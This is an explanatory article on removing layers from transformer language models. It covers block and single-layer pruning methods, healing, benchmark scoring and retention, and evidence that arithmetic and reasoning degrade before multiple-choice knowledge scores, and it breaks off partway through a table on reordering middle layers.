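# Removing layers from transformer language models: which abilities fail first

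## What a layer does and how its removal is tested

Layer removal deletes whole layers from a trained language model. Engineers use it to make models smaller and faster, and usually call it layer pruning or depth pruning. Researchers also use it to study how models work. They remove a layer, test the model again and infer from the new mistakes what the layer had contributed. In these experiments, accuracy on multiple-choice knowledge questions often holds until the removal fraction (layers removed divided by layers in the full model) reaches a threshold, then drops abruptly towards chance. Arithmetic and multi-step reasoning tend to fail much earlier.

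### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 2, a family of openly downloadable models from Meta, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. Given a stretch of text, a model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To produce a longer text, the software picks one token, appends it to the input and runs the model again.

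Nearly all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers with the same structure but different weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The smallest Llama 2 model has 32 layers and the largest has 80. Before the first layer, the model looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each token of the input. Each layer then computes an adjustment to every vector.

A layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part, or MLP (for multilayer perceptron), works on each token's vector separately. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the order of operations for a vector x that enters the layer:

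1. The attention part takes a copy of x, rescaled to a standard size, and returns a vector a.
2. The layer adds a to x.
3. The MLP part takes a rescaled copy of x + a and returns a vector m.
4. The layer passes on x + a + m.

The layer's contribution is a + m, the difference between its output and its input. Researchers call the running vector the residual stream because layers add to it rather than replace it, as *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) explains.

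With the whole contribution abbreviated to f, the update at layer l is

x(l+1) = x(l) + f(x(l)),

where f has different weights in each layer. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, unroll this equation over a model with L layers:

x(L) = x(0) + f(x(0)) + f(x(1)) + … + f(x(L−1)).

The final vector is the original token vector plus one contribution from each layer. A last matrix multiplication turns this vector into one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum.

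### What deletion changes

Gromov and colleagues point out that the terms in the sum are not independent, since each layer computes its contribution from the output of the layer before. So even in a model with 80 layers, the sum alone is no reason to expect that removing one or two will hardly matter.

A model with three layers, A, B and C, is enough to show the difference. Let x₀ be the token vector, x₁ the stream after A, and x₂ the stream after B. The full model ends with

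x₀ + A(x₀) + B(x₁) + C(x₂).

After the deletion of B, it ends with

x₀ + A(x₀) + C(x₁).

Removing B eliminates its contribution and also changes C's, because C now receives x₁ instead of x₂. The total change is B(x₁) + [C(x₂) − C(x₁)]. The first term is the direct loss. The second comes from what Gromov and colleagues call a mismatch, because training fitted C's weights to B's output, not to A's. In a deeper model, C's altered output also changes the input to every later layer.

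A model can survive losing a layer that barely changed the stream, because x₁ is then close to x₂ and C receives nearly the input it was trained on. There are two reasons to expect late layers to be easier to remove. First, deleting a later layer disturbs fewer subsequent layers. Second, as Csordás and colleagues explain, the stream grows longer as layers add to it, while the rescaling at the entrance of each part gives all contributions about the same expected size in an untrained model. An addition of fixed size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Training could compensate with larger weights in later layers, but most training recipes penalize large weights.

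### Blocks, scattered layers and single layers

There are 25 ways to remove eight adjacent layers from a 32-layer model, and more than ten million ways to remove any eight. Nobody tests them all, so experimenters follow one of a few procedures.

Removing a contiguous block means deleting neighbouring layers and connecting the layers on either side. Gromov and colleagues first fix the number of layers to remove, n. For every possible starting layer, they measure the angle between the stream's vector before the block and its vector n layers later, at the last token of a text, and average this angle over many texts. They delete the block with the smallest average angle and pass its input directly to the layer that followed it. However long the block is, its removal creates only one join where a layer receives an unfamiliar kind of input.

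Scattered removal takes layers from different places in the stack. Gromov and colleagues expect it to work less well than removing adjacent layers, since every gap creates a separate mismatch. Some evidence suggests that a model can still do a narrow task after losing many scattered layers. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) tests this on *indirect object identification*, in which a model must complete a sentence with the right one of two names. Its greedy procedure removes the layer whose loss lowers accuracy least, tests the model again, and repeats. About half of the layers could be removed with little effect on accuracy. Mamba is not a transformer, though its layers also add to a residual stream, and the finding also held in GPT-2 Small, which is a transformer. However, the task is simple, and the procedure chose which layers to remove by their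 effect on that same task.

In single-layer removal, the experimenter removes one layer, tests the model, restores the layer and moves to the next, so a 32-layer model yields 32 results. In code, this can be as simple as setting the layer's contribution to zero. In the Mamba experiment, this method identified layers 0 and 39 as necessary for the task. Single-layer removal locates damage far more precisely than removing a block does, but it can miss layers that duplicate each other's work, because each appears unnecessary while the other is in place.

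Some studies remove only the attention part or only the MLP part of a layer. Removing the MLP part takes out far more weights. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed eight attention parts from Mistral-7B, which left 6.8 billion of its 7.1 billion weights. Removing eight MLP parts left 5.7 billion. Some studies test the model straight after the cut, while others first train it further to help the remaining parts work together, which is called healing.

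### Two ways of marking an answer

Free text is hard to grade automatically because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes multiple choice as the most common way to avoid this problem. Multiple choice allows likelihood scoring, which uses the probability the model assigns to each option and doesn't require it to generate any text.

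One question in MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, …, 100, and offers 75, 76, 22 and 23 as options A to D. The prompt ends with "Answer:". In the test setup from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020), the software compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the next token and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. Suppose the probabilities are 1%, 2%, 0.4% and 0.3%. The software selects B, which is correct, although the model gives other tokens more than 96% of the probability. If removing layers halved all four values, the score would stay the same.

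Where the options are phrases, the software scores each one by adding up the log probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the question and the tokens before it. Every extra token lowers the sum, which favours short options, so evaluators often divide by the phrase's length. Such choices affect the scores of even an intact model. Biderman and colleagues tested Mistral-7B on ARC, a set of school science questions, in two common formats. It scored 50.1% when the software compared the answer texts and 72.4% when the prompt listed the options and the software compared their letters. An older model, GPT-NeoX-20B, did better with the answer texts (38.0%) than with the letters (26.6%). A score after layer removal therefore means little without the full model's score in the same format.

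In generated-answer scoring, the model writes out its answer. In one word problem from the benchmark GSM8K, reproduced in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and to half as many in May, and the model must work out how many she sold in total. It has to write something like "half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72", one token at a time, and a program then extracts the final number and compares it with 72. Each token must score higher than every other token in the vocabulary, not just three other answer letters. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next, so a model that writes 26 for half of 48 will probably add 48 and 26 correctly and still get the wrong answer.

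The two methods also differ in how many times they run the model. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) counts one run per option for a multiple-choice question and one run per token for a written answer, so a 100-token solution takes 100 successive runs through the remaining layers.

### The benchmarks

A small set of public tests, or benchmarks, recurs throughout the experiments.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Usual scoring | Score from guessing |
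|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects, four options each | Likelihood | 25% |
| BoolQ | A yes or no to a real search query, with a Wikipedia passage supplied | Likelihood | 50% |
| HellaSwag | The most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, from four | Likelihood | 25% |
| TriviaQA | Short answers to trivia questions | Generated answer | About 0% |
| NQ-Open | Short factual answers to real search queries, with no passage supplied | Generated answer | About 0% |
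| GSM8K | Solutions to grade-school word problems | Generated answer | About 0% |
| MATH500 | Solutions to 500 competition mathematics problems | Generated answer | About 0% |
| AIME24 | Whole-number answers to the 30 problems of a 2024 American mathematics contest | Generated answer | About 0% |
| HumanEval+ | Short Python programs, which must pass a set of automatic tests | Generated answer | About 0% |

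The labels "knowledge" and "reasoning" fit these tests only loosely. Many of MMLU's 15,908 questions, like the one about the list of numbers, require calculation more than factual recall. BoolQ supplies the relevant passage, so it tests reading more than memory. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) found in *BoolQ* that fewer than 40% of its questions can be answered by recognizing a paraphrase alone, and that the rest need further inference. HellaSwag tests common sense, which Gromov and colleagues class with reasoning. GSM8K is a fairly pure test of reasoning. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) collected its 8,500 problems in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. The problems are conceptually simple, and a standard solution takes two to eight calculations.

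A more serious difficulty is that benchmarks on different subjects also tend to use different answer formats. The mathematics benchmarks all require written answers, while MMLU, the most popular knowledge benchmark, offers four options. If a reduced model keeps its MMLU score but its GSM8K score falls, the cause may be the arithmetic, the writing, or the number of tokens in the answer. TriviaQA and NQ-Open help separate subject from format because they test factual knowledge with written answers.

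### Retention

To compare tests with different starting scores, researchers compute retention, the share of the full model's score that the reduced model keeps. Raw retention is the reduced score divided by the full score. It flatters tests on which guessing pays, and a second version corrects for that:

corrected retention = (reduced score − chance) / (full score − chance).

When He and colleagues removed eight MLP parts from Mistral-7B-Instruct, its BoolQ accuracy fell from 85.9% to 78.2%. Raw retention is 78.2 / 85.9, or 91%. Subtracting the 50% chance accuracy from both scores gives a corrected retention of 28.2 / 35.9, or 79%, which is a loss of 21% rather than 9%. A model that guessed at random would have a raw retention of 58% and a corrected retention of zero. On GSM8K, guessing almost never gives the right answer, so the two measures are nearly the same. Raw retention therefore makes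 multiple-choice abilities look more robust than written arithmetic even when the damage is equal.

The right chance level is debatable. Clark and colleagues report that about 62% of BoolQ's answers are "yes", so a model that always answers yes scores 12 points above random guessing. With 62% as the baseline, the same fall from 85.9% to 78.2% gives a retention of 67%.

Corrected retention becomes unstable when the full model scores little above chance. On a four-option test, a drop from 27% to 26% gives a retention of 50%, though the drop may be noise. Retention is also unstable on small tests. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so a model that solves six of them before the cut and four afterwards has a retention of 67%, a change of only two answers.

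## Up to 2024: knowledge questions survive until a threshold

The first evidence that a trained network can still work without one of its layers came from image recognition. In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) compared two kinds of network on small photographs. In VGG, an older design, each layer passes on only its own output. Deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. A residual network adds each layer's output to its input, as a transformer does. The one they tested had 110 layers, grouped into 54 modules, and deleting almost any single module made no noticeable difference. Deleting one of the few modules that shrink the image had a modest effect.

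Their explanation counts the paths through the network. With two modules, f₁ and f₂, the output is

y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)).

The input can reach the output through both modules, through either one alone or through neither, which makes four paths. Each additional module doubles the number of paths, so deleting one leaves half of them intact. VGG has a single path, and any deletion breaks it. The residual network's error rose smoothly as Veit and colleagues deleted more modules, and it was still around 20% after ten deletions, when only about one path in a thousand remained. The path count is a simplification, because f₂ works on the sum y₀ + f₁(y₀) and its output doesn't divide neatly into one share per path.

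At first, transformers seemed to need special training before they could lose layers. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) introduced LayerDrop, which skips each layer at random during training with a probability of 0.2. They could then delete every other layer of a 16-layer language model and use the remaining eight without further training. The smaller model had a perplexity of 20.78, which further training improved only to 20.56. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. A value of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Transformers trained without LayerDrop did poorly after the same kind of cut.

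Fan and colleagues also found that the first and last layers matter most, and that removing consecutive layers is harmful. The 2024 experiments fit the first finding better than the second, since they successfully removed long consecutive blocks. LayerDrop training may explain the difference. At a rate of 0.2, LayerDrop skips about three of 16 layers at a time, so the model had almost no training with eight neighbouring layers missing. The most harmful cuts also removed half the stack, including the first or last layer.

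In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) tested an ordinary transformer and got a result much like the one from image networks. They removed each of the 32 layers of Pythia 6.9B in turn, passing its input on unchanged. Only the first layer was crucial, and removing any other barely raised perplexity. Their main method, the tuned lens, suggests why. It uses a small trained correction for each layer to turn the residual stream after that layer into a prediction of the next token. These predictions improve from layer to layer and converge smoothly on the final one, so most layers make only a small refinement. However, the test removed only one layer at a time, and it measured how well the model predicted text on average, not its performance on any particular task.

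### ShortGPT and Block Influence

To remove many layers, an experimenter has to decide which ones. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, rank them by Block Influence, which measures how far a layer turns the residual stream away from its previous direction:

BI(l) = 1 − average of [ x(l) · x(l+1) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(l+1)‖) ].

Here x(l) is the vector that enters layer l, x(l+1) is the vector that leaves it, and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The average covers all tokens in a set of sample texts, which Men and colleagues took from PG19, a collection of books. The method needs no questions or answers. It deletes the layers with the lowest scores and uses the rest without further training.

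The growth of the stream helps to explain why deep layers get low scores. If every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the stream, the stream has length √L after L layers, and the cosine similarity across the next layer is √L / √(L+1). The next layer's Block Influence is then 0.11 after four layers and 0.02 after 25, although the added vectors are equally long. This argument applies only to untrained models, but Men and colleagues observed the same trend in trained ones. A low score therefore partly reflects a layer's position. The score also measures only the size of the change, and a small change can still decide which token the model ranks highest.

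They tested the method on two sizes of Llama 2 and two of Baichuan 2, a family trained mainly on Chinese text. The table shows results for three of the 13 benchmarks. In XSum, the model writes a one-sentence summary of a document.

| Model | Layers removed (counting from 0) | MMLU | HellaSwag | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9 (21–29) | 45.4 → 44.0 | 71.3 → 53.0 | 19.4 → 0.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 10 (26–35) | 55.0 → 54.7 | 74.8 → 66.6 | 23.5 → 17.6 |
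| Baichuan2-7B | 9 (22–30) | 53.9 → 45.8 | 67.6 → 57.0 | 20.8 → 0.0 |
| Baichuan2-13B | 10 (26–35) | 59.5 → 52.1 | 71.1 → 60.6 | 25.0 → 15.1 |

Block Influence scores each layer separately, so the layers selected for removal could have come from anywhere in the stack. In all four models, they formed one unbroken run about two-thirds of the way up, ending shortly before the final layers.

Removing 9 of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers lowered its MMLU score by only 1.4 points, a corrected retention of 93%. Removing a quarter of the 13B model's layers lowered its score by 0.3 points, although the paper's introduction gives the score after removal as 52.2, which would be a loss of 2.8 points. The Baichuan models had lower corrected retentions, of 72% and 79%.

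Men and colleagues report keeping about 90% of performance after removing about 25% of the parameters. This figure averages raw retention over all benchmarks, including some on which the full model did no better than chance. Llama-2-7B scored 33% on a Chinese inference test with three possible answers and exactly 50% on a pronoun test with two. It showed no ability on either test that pruning could reduce, so both raise the average. On HellaSwag, where the full model was well above chance, retention corrected for chance was 61%. HellaSwag is multiple-choice, like MMLU, so whether a test uses multiple-choice or written answers can't explain the whole difference between tests.

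Yet scores fell most on tasks that required written answers. Both 7B models practically stopped producing usable summaries, while the 13B models kept 60% to 75% of their XSum scores. Men and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate over a written answer and that larger models withstand them better. They also replaced the missing layers of Llama-2-7B with small MLPs and trained the model on 50 billion tokens, but its XSum score rose only from 0.7 to 4.9.

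A comparison in the same paper suggests that whether MMLU or XSum suffers more depends on the pruning method, so XSum is not simply the more fragile test. LLM-Pruner, an earlier method, removes groups of weights inside the layers instead of whole layers. When it removed 27% of Llama-2-7B's parameters, the model scored 23.3% on MMLU, no better than guessing, but still 11.5 on XSum. Removing whole layers left it with 44.0% on MMLU and 0.7 on XSum, and Baichuan2-7B shows the same reversal. Neuropsychologists call this pattern, in which two kinds of damage each harm a different ability more, a double dissociation. In the two 13B models, however, removing layers preserved MMLU far better than LLM-Pruner did and XSum about equally well, so the reversal may be limited to smaller models.

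### The angle across a block

Gromov and colleagues worked independently and arrived at a closely related method. Their angular distance across the n layers that start at layer l is

d = (1/π) arccos [ x(l) · x(l+n) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(l+n)‖) ].

The expression in brackets is again the cosine similarity. The arccosine turns it into an angle in radians, and dividing by π scales the result so that it is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at a right angle and 1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. If the cosine similarity is 0.95, the angle is 0.318 radians, or about 18 degrees, and the angular distance is 0.10. A single layer with this cosine similarity has a Block Influence of 0.05.

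Applied to the same pairs of vectors, the two measures always rank the changes in the same order. But Block Influence measures the change across a single layer, while Gromov and colleagues measure it across a whole block of layers.

The angular distance between the two ends of a block is a better guide to the mismatch at the cut than the separate scores of its layers, because small turns can add up or cancel out. Suppose that nine layers in a row each have a Block Influence of 0.05. If each layer turns the stream at right angles to all the earlier turns, the cosines multiply to 0.95⁹ = 0.63, and the angular distance across the block is 0.28. If later layers undo the turns of earlier ones, the distance can be close to zero. If all nine turn the stream the same way, it reaches 0.91, which is almost the opposite direction.

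Gromov and colleagues used this distance to choose blocks in seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters: three sizes of Llama 2, two of Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral-7B and Microsoft's Phi-2. In most of them, deep layers resembled their neighbours much more than shallow layers did, but blocks that included the final layer had distances at or near the maximum. The Qwen models also had some shallow blocks whose input and output were unusually similar. *Attention Is All You Need But You Don't Need All Of It* (2024) reports the same general trend for Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B, and also finds that the last layer changes the stream most.

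After removing layers, Gromov and colleagues trained each model further, a step called healing. This took 5,000 steps, each using 16 passages of web text. The passages had up to 2,048 tokens for models of 7 billion parameters or fewer and up to 4,096 for larger ones, for a total of 164 million or 328 million tokens. Even the larger total is less than 0.02% of the more than two trillion tokens on which Meta trained Llama 2. To save memory, they used QLoRA, which stores the existing weights at low precision, freezes them and trains only small additions to them. Each experiment needed only one graphics processor.

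The additions can be very small. QLoRA builds on LoRA, which represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, whose width is called the rank. For a 4,000 by 11,000 matrix, a rank of 2 means training 30,000 numbers instead of 44 million. Gromov and colleagues used rank 64 for most models but 2 for Llama-2-7B, 4 for Mistral-7B and 8 for Llama-2-70B. Lower ranks generally gave better MMLU scores, perhaps because they reduced overfitting to the web text. Because the researchers chose these lower ranks by MMLU accuracy, the healed MMLU scores of these three models may be slightly too high.

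### Where accuracy collapses

With healing, MMLU accuracy stays nearly level as the removed block grows, then drops abruptly to about 25%, the score from guessing. The threshold differs widely between model families.

| Models | Layers in the full model | Approximate MMLU threshold | Layers removed at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | 45–55% | 14–18, 18–22 and 36–44 |
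| Mistral-7B | 32 | 35% | 11 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 25% | 8 |
| Qwen-7B and 14B | 32 and 40 | 20% | 6 and 8 |

About half the layers of the large Llama 2 model contributed almost nothing measurable to its score on a broad exam. The number of layers that can be removed depends heavily on the model, even among models of the same depth. Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-2 and Qwen-7B all have 32 layers, but Llama-2-7B could lose more than twice as many as Qwen-7B before its accuracy collapsed. Gromov and colleagues suspect that Qwen's similar shallow blocks explain its low threshold. They also ask whether longer training makes layers harder to remove, but they didn't test this.

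In Llama-2-13B, the pattern held when the number or order of worked examples in the MMLU prompt changed, and when the random seed used in healing changed. The choice of layers matters considerably more. In Llama-2-7B, removing random layers or the shallowest layers lowered MMLU accuracy more than removing the block with the smallest angular distance.

Results on BoolQ were similar. Accuracy held up until 20% to 55% of the layers were removed, depending on the model, and then fell to the level of guessing. Healing made more difference than it did on MMLU. BoolQ tests reading more than memory, so the finding extends beyond recall. Models missing many layers could still read a paragraph well enough to answer a question about it, at least when there were only two possible answers.

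Men and colleagues also saw a sudden drop in MMLU, without healing, and took it as a sign that the cut had reached certain critical layers. Gromov and colleagues point out that Sajjad and colleagues (2023) had earlier removed layers from BERT-style models and found no sharp transition, even though they retrained the models. Those models see a whole sentence at once and don't predict the next token, and they had only a few hundred million parameters, so either their design or their size could explain the difference.

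### Prediction gets worse long before answers do

Gromov and colleagues also measured next-token loss on 60,000 passages of web text that they had not used for healing. The loss at one position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one in eight gives a loss of 2.08, and an average loss of 2.08 corresponds to a perplexity of 8. Models with large vocabularies have more tokens to choose from, so the researchers divide the loss by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A model that gave all 32,000 of Llama 2's tokens the same probability would have a loss of 10.4, which becomes 1 on this scale, and an average loss of 2.08 becomes 0.2.

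Without healing, the loss also jumps at the threshold. With healing, it rises slowly and continuously, even at the threshold where MMLU accuracy collapses. In Llama-2-70B, this slow rise continues up to a removal fraction of at least 80%. Before the threshold, the loss is already rising while MMLU accuracy hardly changes.

Men and colleagues provide numbers for this second half of the contrast. They removed layers from a compressed version of Llama-2-7B that stores its weights at reduced precision, and didn't heal it:

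| Layers left | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8.0 | 43.2 |
| 29 | 9.4 | 42.3 |
| 27 | 11.4 | 43.2 |
| 24 | 22.3 | 41.7 |
| 23 | 40.8 | 43.4 |

With 23 layers, the model's MMLU accuracy was 0.2 points higher than at the start, but its perplexity had risen from eight to 41, meaning it was as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 41 equally likely candidates. This increase agrees with the XSum results, where the ordinary version of Llama-2-7B lost almost its entire score after the same number of deletions.

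The layers in the middle of the deep half therefore contribute to the model's predictions, but MMLU's comparison of four answer letters doesn't detect their contribution. Average loss and MMLU also differ in subject, because most tokens in ordinary text don't complete an exam answer. Average loss could rise because of many small errors in style, grammar and local detail that are unrelated to MMLU's questions.

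The smooth loss curve also makes it less likely that the threshold marks the removal of a single indispensable layer, since removing such a layer would probably damage prediction suddenly too. This evidence isn't decisive, because healing might repair that damage for ordinary text but not for exam questions. Gromov and colleagues did not explain why healing removes the jump in the loss but not the sudden drop in accuracy, and detailed explanations of that drop appeared only in 2026.

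### The deepest layers except the last

If deep layers resemble each other so closely, measuring angles may be unnecessary. Gromov and colleagues therefore tried a simpler rule on Llama-2-70B, keeping the final layer and deleting the n layers before it. This rule does not require running the full model, which may not fit on the available hardware.

An experiment by Men and colleagues on Llama-2-7B shows why the final layer is kept. Deleting the whole layer raised the model's perplexity on book excerpts from 7.60 to 13.37. Deleting only the layer's attention part raised it to 7.65, and deleting only the MLP part raised it to 12.35. They conclude that the final MLP works together with the matrix that converts the stream into logits, and is part of the output step.

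Without healing, the simpler rule caused MMLU and BoolQ accuracy to fall quickly towards chance as more layers were removed, and the loss rose steeply after even small cuts. With healing, the two rules gave similar accuracy and almost identical loss curves. Choosing the block by angle preserved accuracy slightly better before the threshold, but the simpler rule may have allowed slightly more layers to be removed before reaching it.

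Healing used only a few hundred million tokens of random web text, which can hardly teach a model law, medicine and the other subjects of MMLU from scratch. Gromov and colleagues infer that healing repairs the mismatch at the cut and doesn't supply new knowledge. If so, the unhealed model still contained most of what it needed to answer the questions, even when it scored close to chance. A collapse after layer removal is therefore weak evidence that the missing layers held the ability, because they may only have put the residual stream into a form that the final layer could use.

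How badly the rule fails without healing may vary. Men and colleagues compared Block Influence with other rankings, including one that removes layers backwards starting with the last. On Llama 2, this ranking did well on MMLU but gave relatively poor perplexity. Exam performance again held up better than prediction, in this case after the removal of the layer that matters most for prediction.

### Two readings

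Gromov and colleagues suggest their results may mean that current training methods don't make proper use of the parameters in the deeper layers, or that the shallow layers play a critical role in storing knowledge. Both could be true. If the deeper layers contribute little, removing them should barely lower scores on any test, but if they do something other than store knowledge, some other kind of test should show the damage.

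The success of the simpler rule, the small angles between deep layers and the growth of the stream with depth all favour the first reading. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) adds more recent support from attention heads, the units that work side by side within each attention part. Some heads attend mostly to a marker at the start of the text that carries no content. In Qwen3-4B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, these heads are concentrated in the deeper layers, and removing them leaves accuracy close to its original level. This shows idle capacity in newer models too, but only in the attention parts. The steady rise in loss is evidence against the strongest version of the reading, in which the deep layers do nothing.

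The survival of MMLU and BoolQ scores supports the second reading, but neither benchmark tests only stored facts. Other methods also place knowledge elsewhere. Gromov and colleagues cite studies that locate factual associations in the middle or final layers, and fact-editing attempts that suggest information is spread over many layers. It is also hard to infer from the thresholds where knowledge is stored. Taken literally, they would mean that Llama 2's knowledge is in the first half of its layers and Qwen's is spread over the first four-fifths. Scores can also fall to chance because the remaining layers don't work well together, even if the knowledge is still there.

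All seven models in this experiment date from 2023, as do Baichuan 2 and the Llama 2 models that Men and colleagues used. At least one newer model has been less tolerant of layer removal. In *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026), removing 7 of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers by Block Influence and then repairing the model lowered its average on five multiple-choice tests from 60.0% to 46.1%. Guessing would earn about 35% on these tests, so, corrected for guessing, the model retained 44% of its score. However, the model is small, and the tests cover school science and common sense, not the subjects of MMLU.

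Later tests narrowed the original claim in other ways. In the final version of the paper by Gromov and colleagues, Llama-2-70B's scores on arithmetic and common-sense tests already fell with the first layers removed. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) concludes that how important a layer appears depends on the task, the scoring method and the model, and that middle and deep layers are essential for reasoning and for writing answers. According to *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing even one layer can sharply reduce scores on GSM8K and on programming problems. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) compares picking an answer from a list with writing one, using only questions that the full model could answer both ways. After pruning, models often failed to write answers that they could still pick from a list.

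## 2024 to early 2025: arithmetic and reasoning fail sooner

If a model predicts text worse with every layer it loses, it should also get worse at some of the tasks people use it for. Yet MMLU and BoolQ scores stayed nearly level up to the threshold while next-token loss kept rising. Gromov and colleagues therefore asked which tasks depend on the deeper layers, and proposed two hypotheses:

- The deeper layers aren't essential for storing knowledge, but they are useful for more complicated computations, such as those involved in reasoning.
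- The deeper layers are necessary when the model has to write many tokens before it answers.

The deeper layers may serve reasoning, long generation, or both. A knowledge test with long written answers can help distinguish these possibilities. Scores should hold up if the deeper layers serve only reasoning, and fall early if they serve long generation.

The first version of the paper, from March 2024, measured only MMLU, BoolQ and next-token loss. The revised version, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, added the tests of the two hypotheses.

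### Three more tests of Llama-2-70B

Gromov and colleagues removed blocks from Llama-2-70B, again choosing them by angle, and gave the model three more tests. These were HellaSwag, GSM8K with one written attempt per problem, and MMLU with a chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Test | How the model answers | What the test measures, according to Gromov and colleagues | Effect of removing layers |
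|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Selects a letter | Knowledge | Level until the threshold |
| MMLU with a chain of thought | Writes out reasoning, then an answer | Knowledge | Fairly level at first, as on MMLU |
| GSM8K | Writes out a solution | Mathematical reasoning | Falls from the first cut |
| HellaSwag | Selects one of four endings | Common-sense reasoning | Falls from the first cut |

The comparison is well designed because each way of answering is used in one knowledge test and one reasoning test. With either way of answering, the knowledge score holds steady while the reasoning score falls. Gromov and colleagues call this initial evidence for the first hypothesis.

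The paper presents its results as curves and describes only their shape, so the finding is more about when scores begin to fall than how far they fall. The finding also comes from a single model.

### Does the chain of thought matter?

The intact model scored about 69% on ordinary MMLU but only about 43% with a chain of thought, or 44 and 18 points above the 25% chance level. Having to write before answering therefore removed more than half of the model's advantage over guessing, even before any layers were removed.

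This makes the level curve harder to interpret. Suppose the model reliably answers some questions correctly and picks at random among four options on the rest. A score of 69% then means it reliably answers 59% of the questions, and a score of 43% means it reliably answers 24%. The questions it still gets right after writing a chain of thought may be mostly the easy ones, which we could expect a damaged model to keep answering correctly the longest.

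The chain of thought may also have little influence on the MMLU answer. A model can explain a point of law poorly and still choose the right option, because the question remains in its input and it can recall the fact directly. In GSM8K, the final number depends on the numbers the model has already written. Errors in a long text do more harm when the answer depends on that text, so the level curve is only weak evidence against the second hypothesis. But it shows that writing many tokens isn't enough to make MMLU accuracy fall early.

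The two 7B models that Men and colleagues tested failed at summarizing, which requires no arithmetic. This is evidence against arithmetic failing sooner, but those models were much smaller and had no healing.

### Why HellaSwag falls

HellaSwag is better evidence that something other than long generation is involved, because the model doesn't generate any text on this test. Men and colleagues had found the same contrast between HellaSwag and MMLU in Llama-2-7B.

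Multiple-choice tests can differ greatly in what they require of a model. Scoring MMLU requires only the probabilities of four letters, while scoring HellaSwag requires those of four whole endings, each many tokens long. Suppose that the right ending and the best wrong ending each have 20 tokens, and that the right ending's total log probability is 1.0 higher, or 0.05 per token. If removing layers lowers the right ending's average log probability per token by 0.06 more than the wrong one's, the model will choose the wrong ending.

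HellaSwag is therefore closer to a test of next-token prediction than MMLU is, and Gromov and colleagues note that HellaSwag scores decline as the model's predictions worsen. The scores could fall early because the model has become slightly worse at predicting everyday text, without losing any reasoning ability. The likely common factor in HellaSwag and GSM8K is that both need accurate probabilities over many tokens.

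The choice of layers may add to the damage on GSM8K. Gromov and colleagues measured the angles on web text, most of which contains no calculations. A layer that changes the residual stream substantially only during arithmetic would have a small average angle on such text, so their method would select it for removal. They mention that one could measure the angles on other datasets, and they leave open whether some way of choosing layers would preserve reasoning. If one did, GSM8K's early fall would be due more to which layers they removed than to how many.

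An older experiment also limits what can be said about reasoning in general. *Towards a Mechanistic Interpretation of Multi-Step Reasoning Capabilities of Language Models* (2023) used ProofWriter, a test in which a model draws conclusions from stated facts and rules. Starting at the top of a 32-layer LLaMA model, the procedure removed the attention part of each layer as long as the total loss on the test stayed below 5%. It removed 13 attention parts, with a total loss of about 2%. On ARC, the school science questions, it removed 15.

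So at least some deduction doesn't need attention in the deeper layers. However, the MLPs stayed in place, and the procedure selected parts by their effect on the same task used for testing. The deductions may also have been short, since about half of the test set's questions with a reasoning depth of zero to four have a depth of zero.

### Skipping, repeating and reordering the middle layers

In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues studied how layers depend on one another by keeping all the layers of trained models and running them in different arrangements, without changing their weights. The title compares the layers to painters who pass a canvas down a line, each adding a few strokes.

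Their main model was Llama-2-7B, which they tested on GSM8K, HellaSwag, ARC, WinoGrande (working out whom or what a pronoun refers to) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage). They left the first and last layers alone and changed the treatment of the middle ones, starting with a few layers at the centre of the stack and widening the stretch step by step. For two middle layers, f and g, and an input x, the main procedures produce the following outputs:

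| Procedure | Output |
|---|---|
| Normal order | x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) |
| Skipping both layers | x |
| Repeating one layer in place of the others | x + f(x) + f(x + f(x)) |
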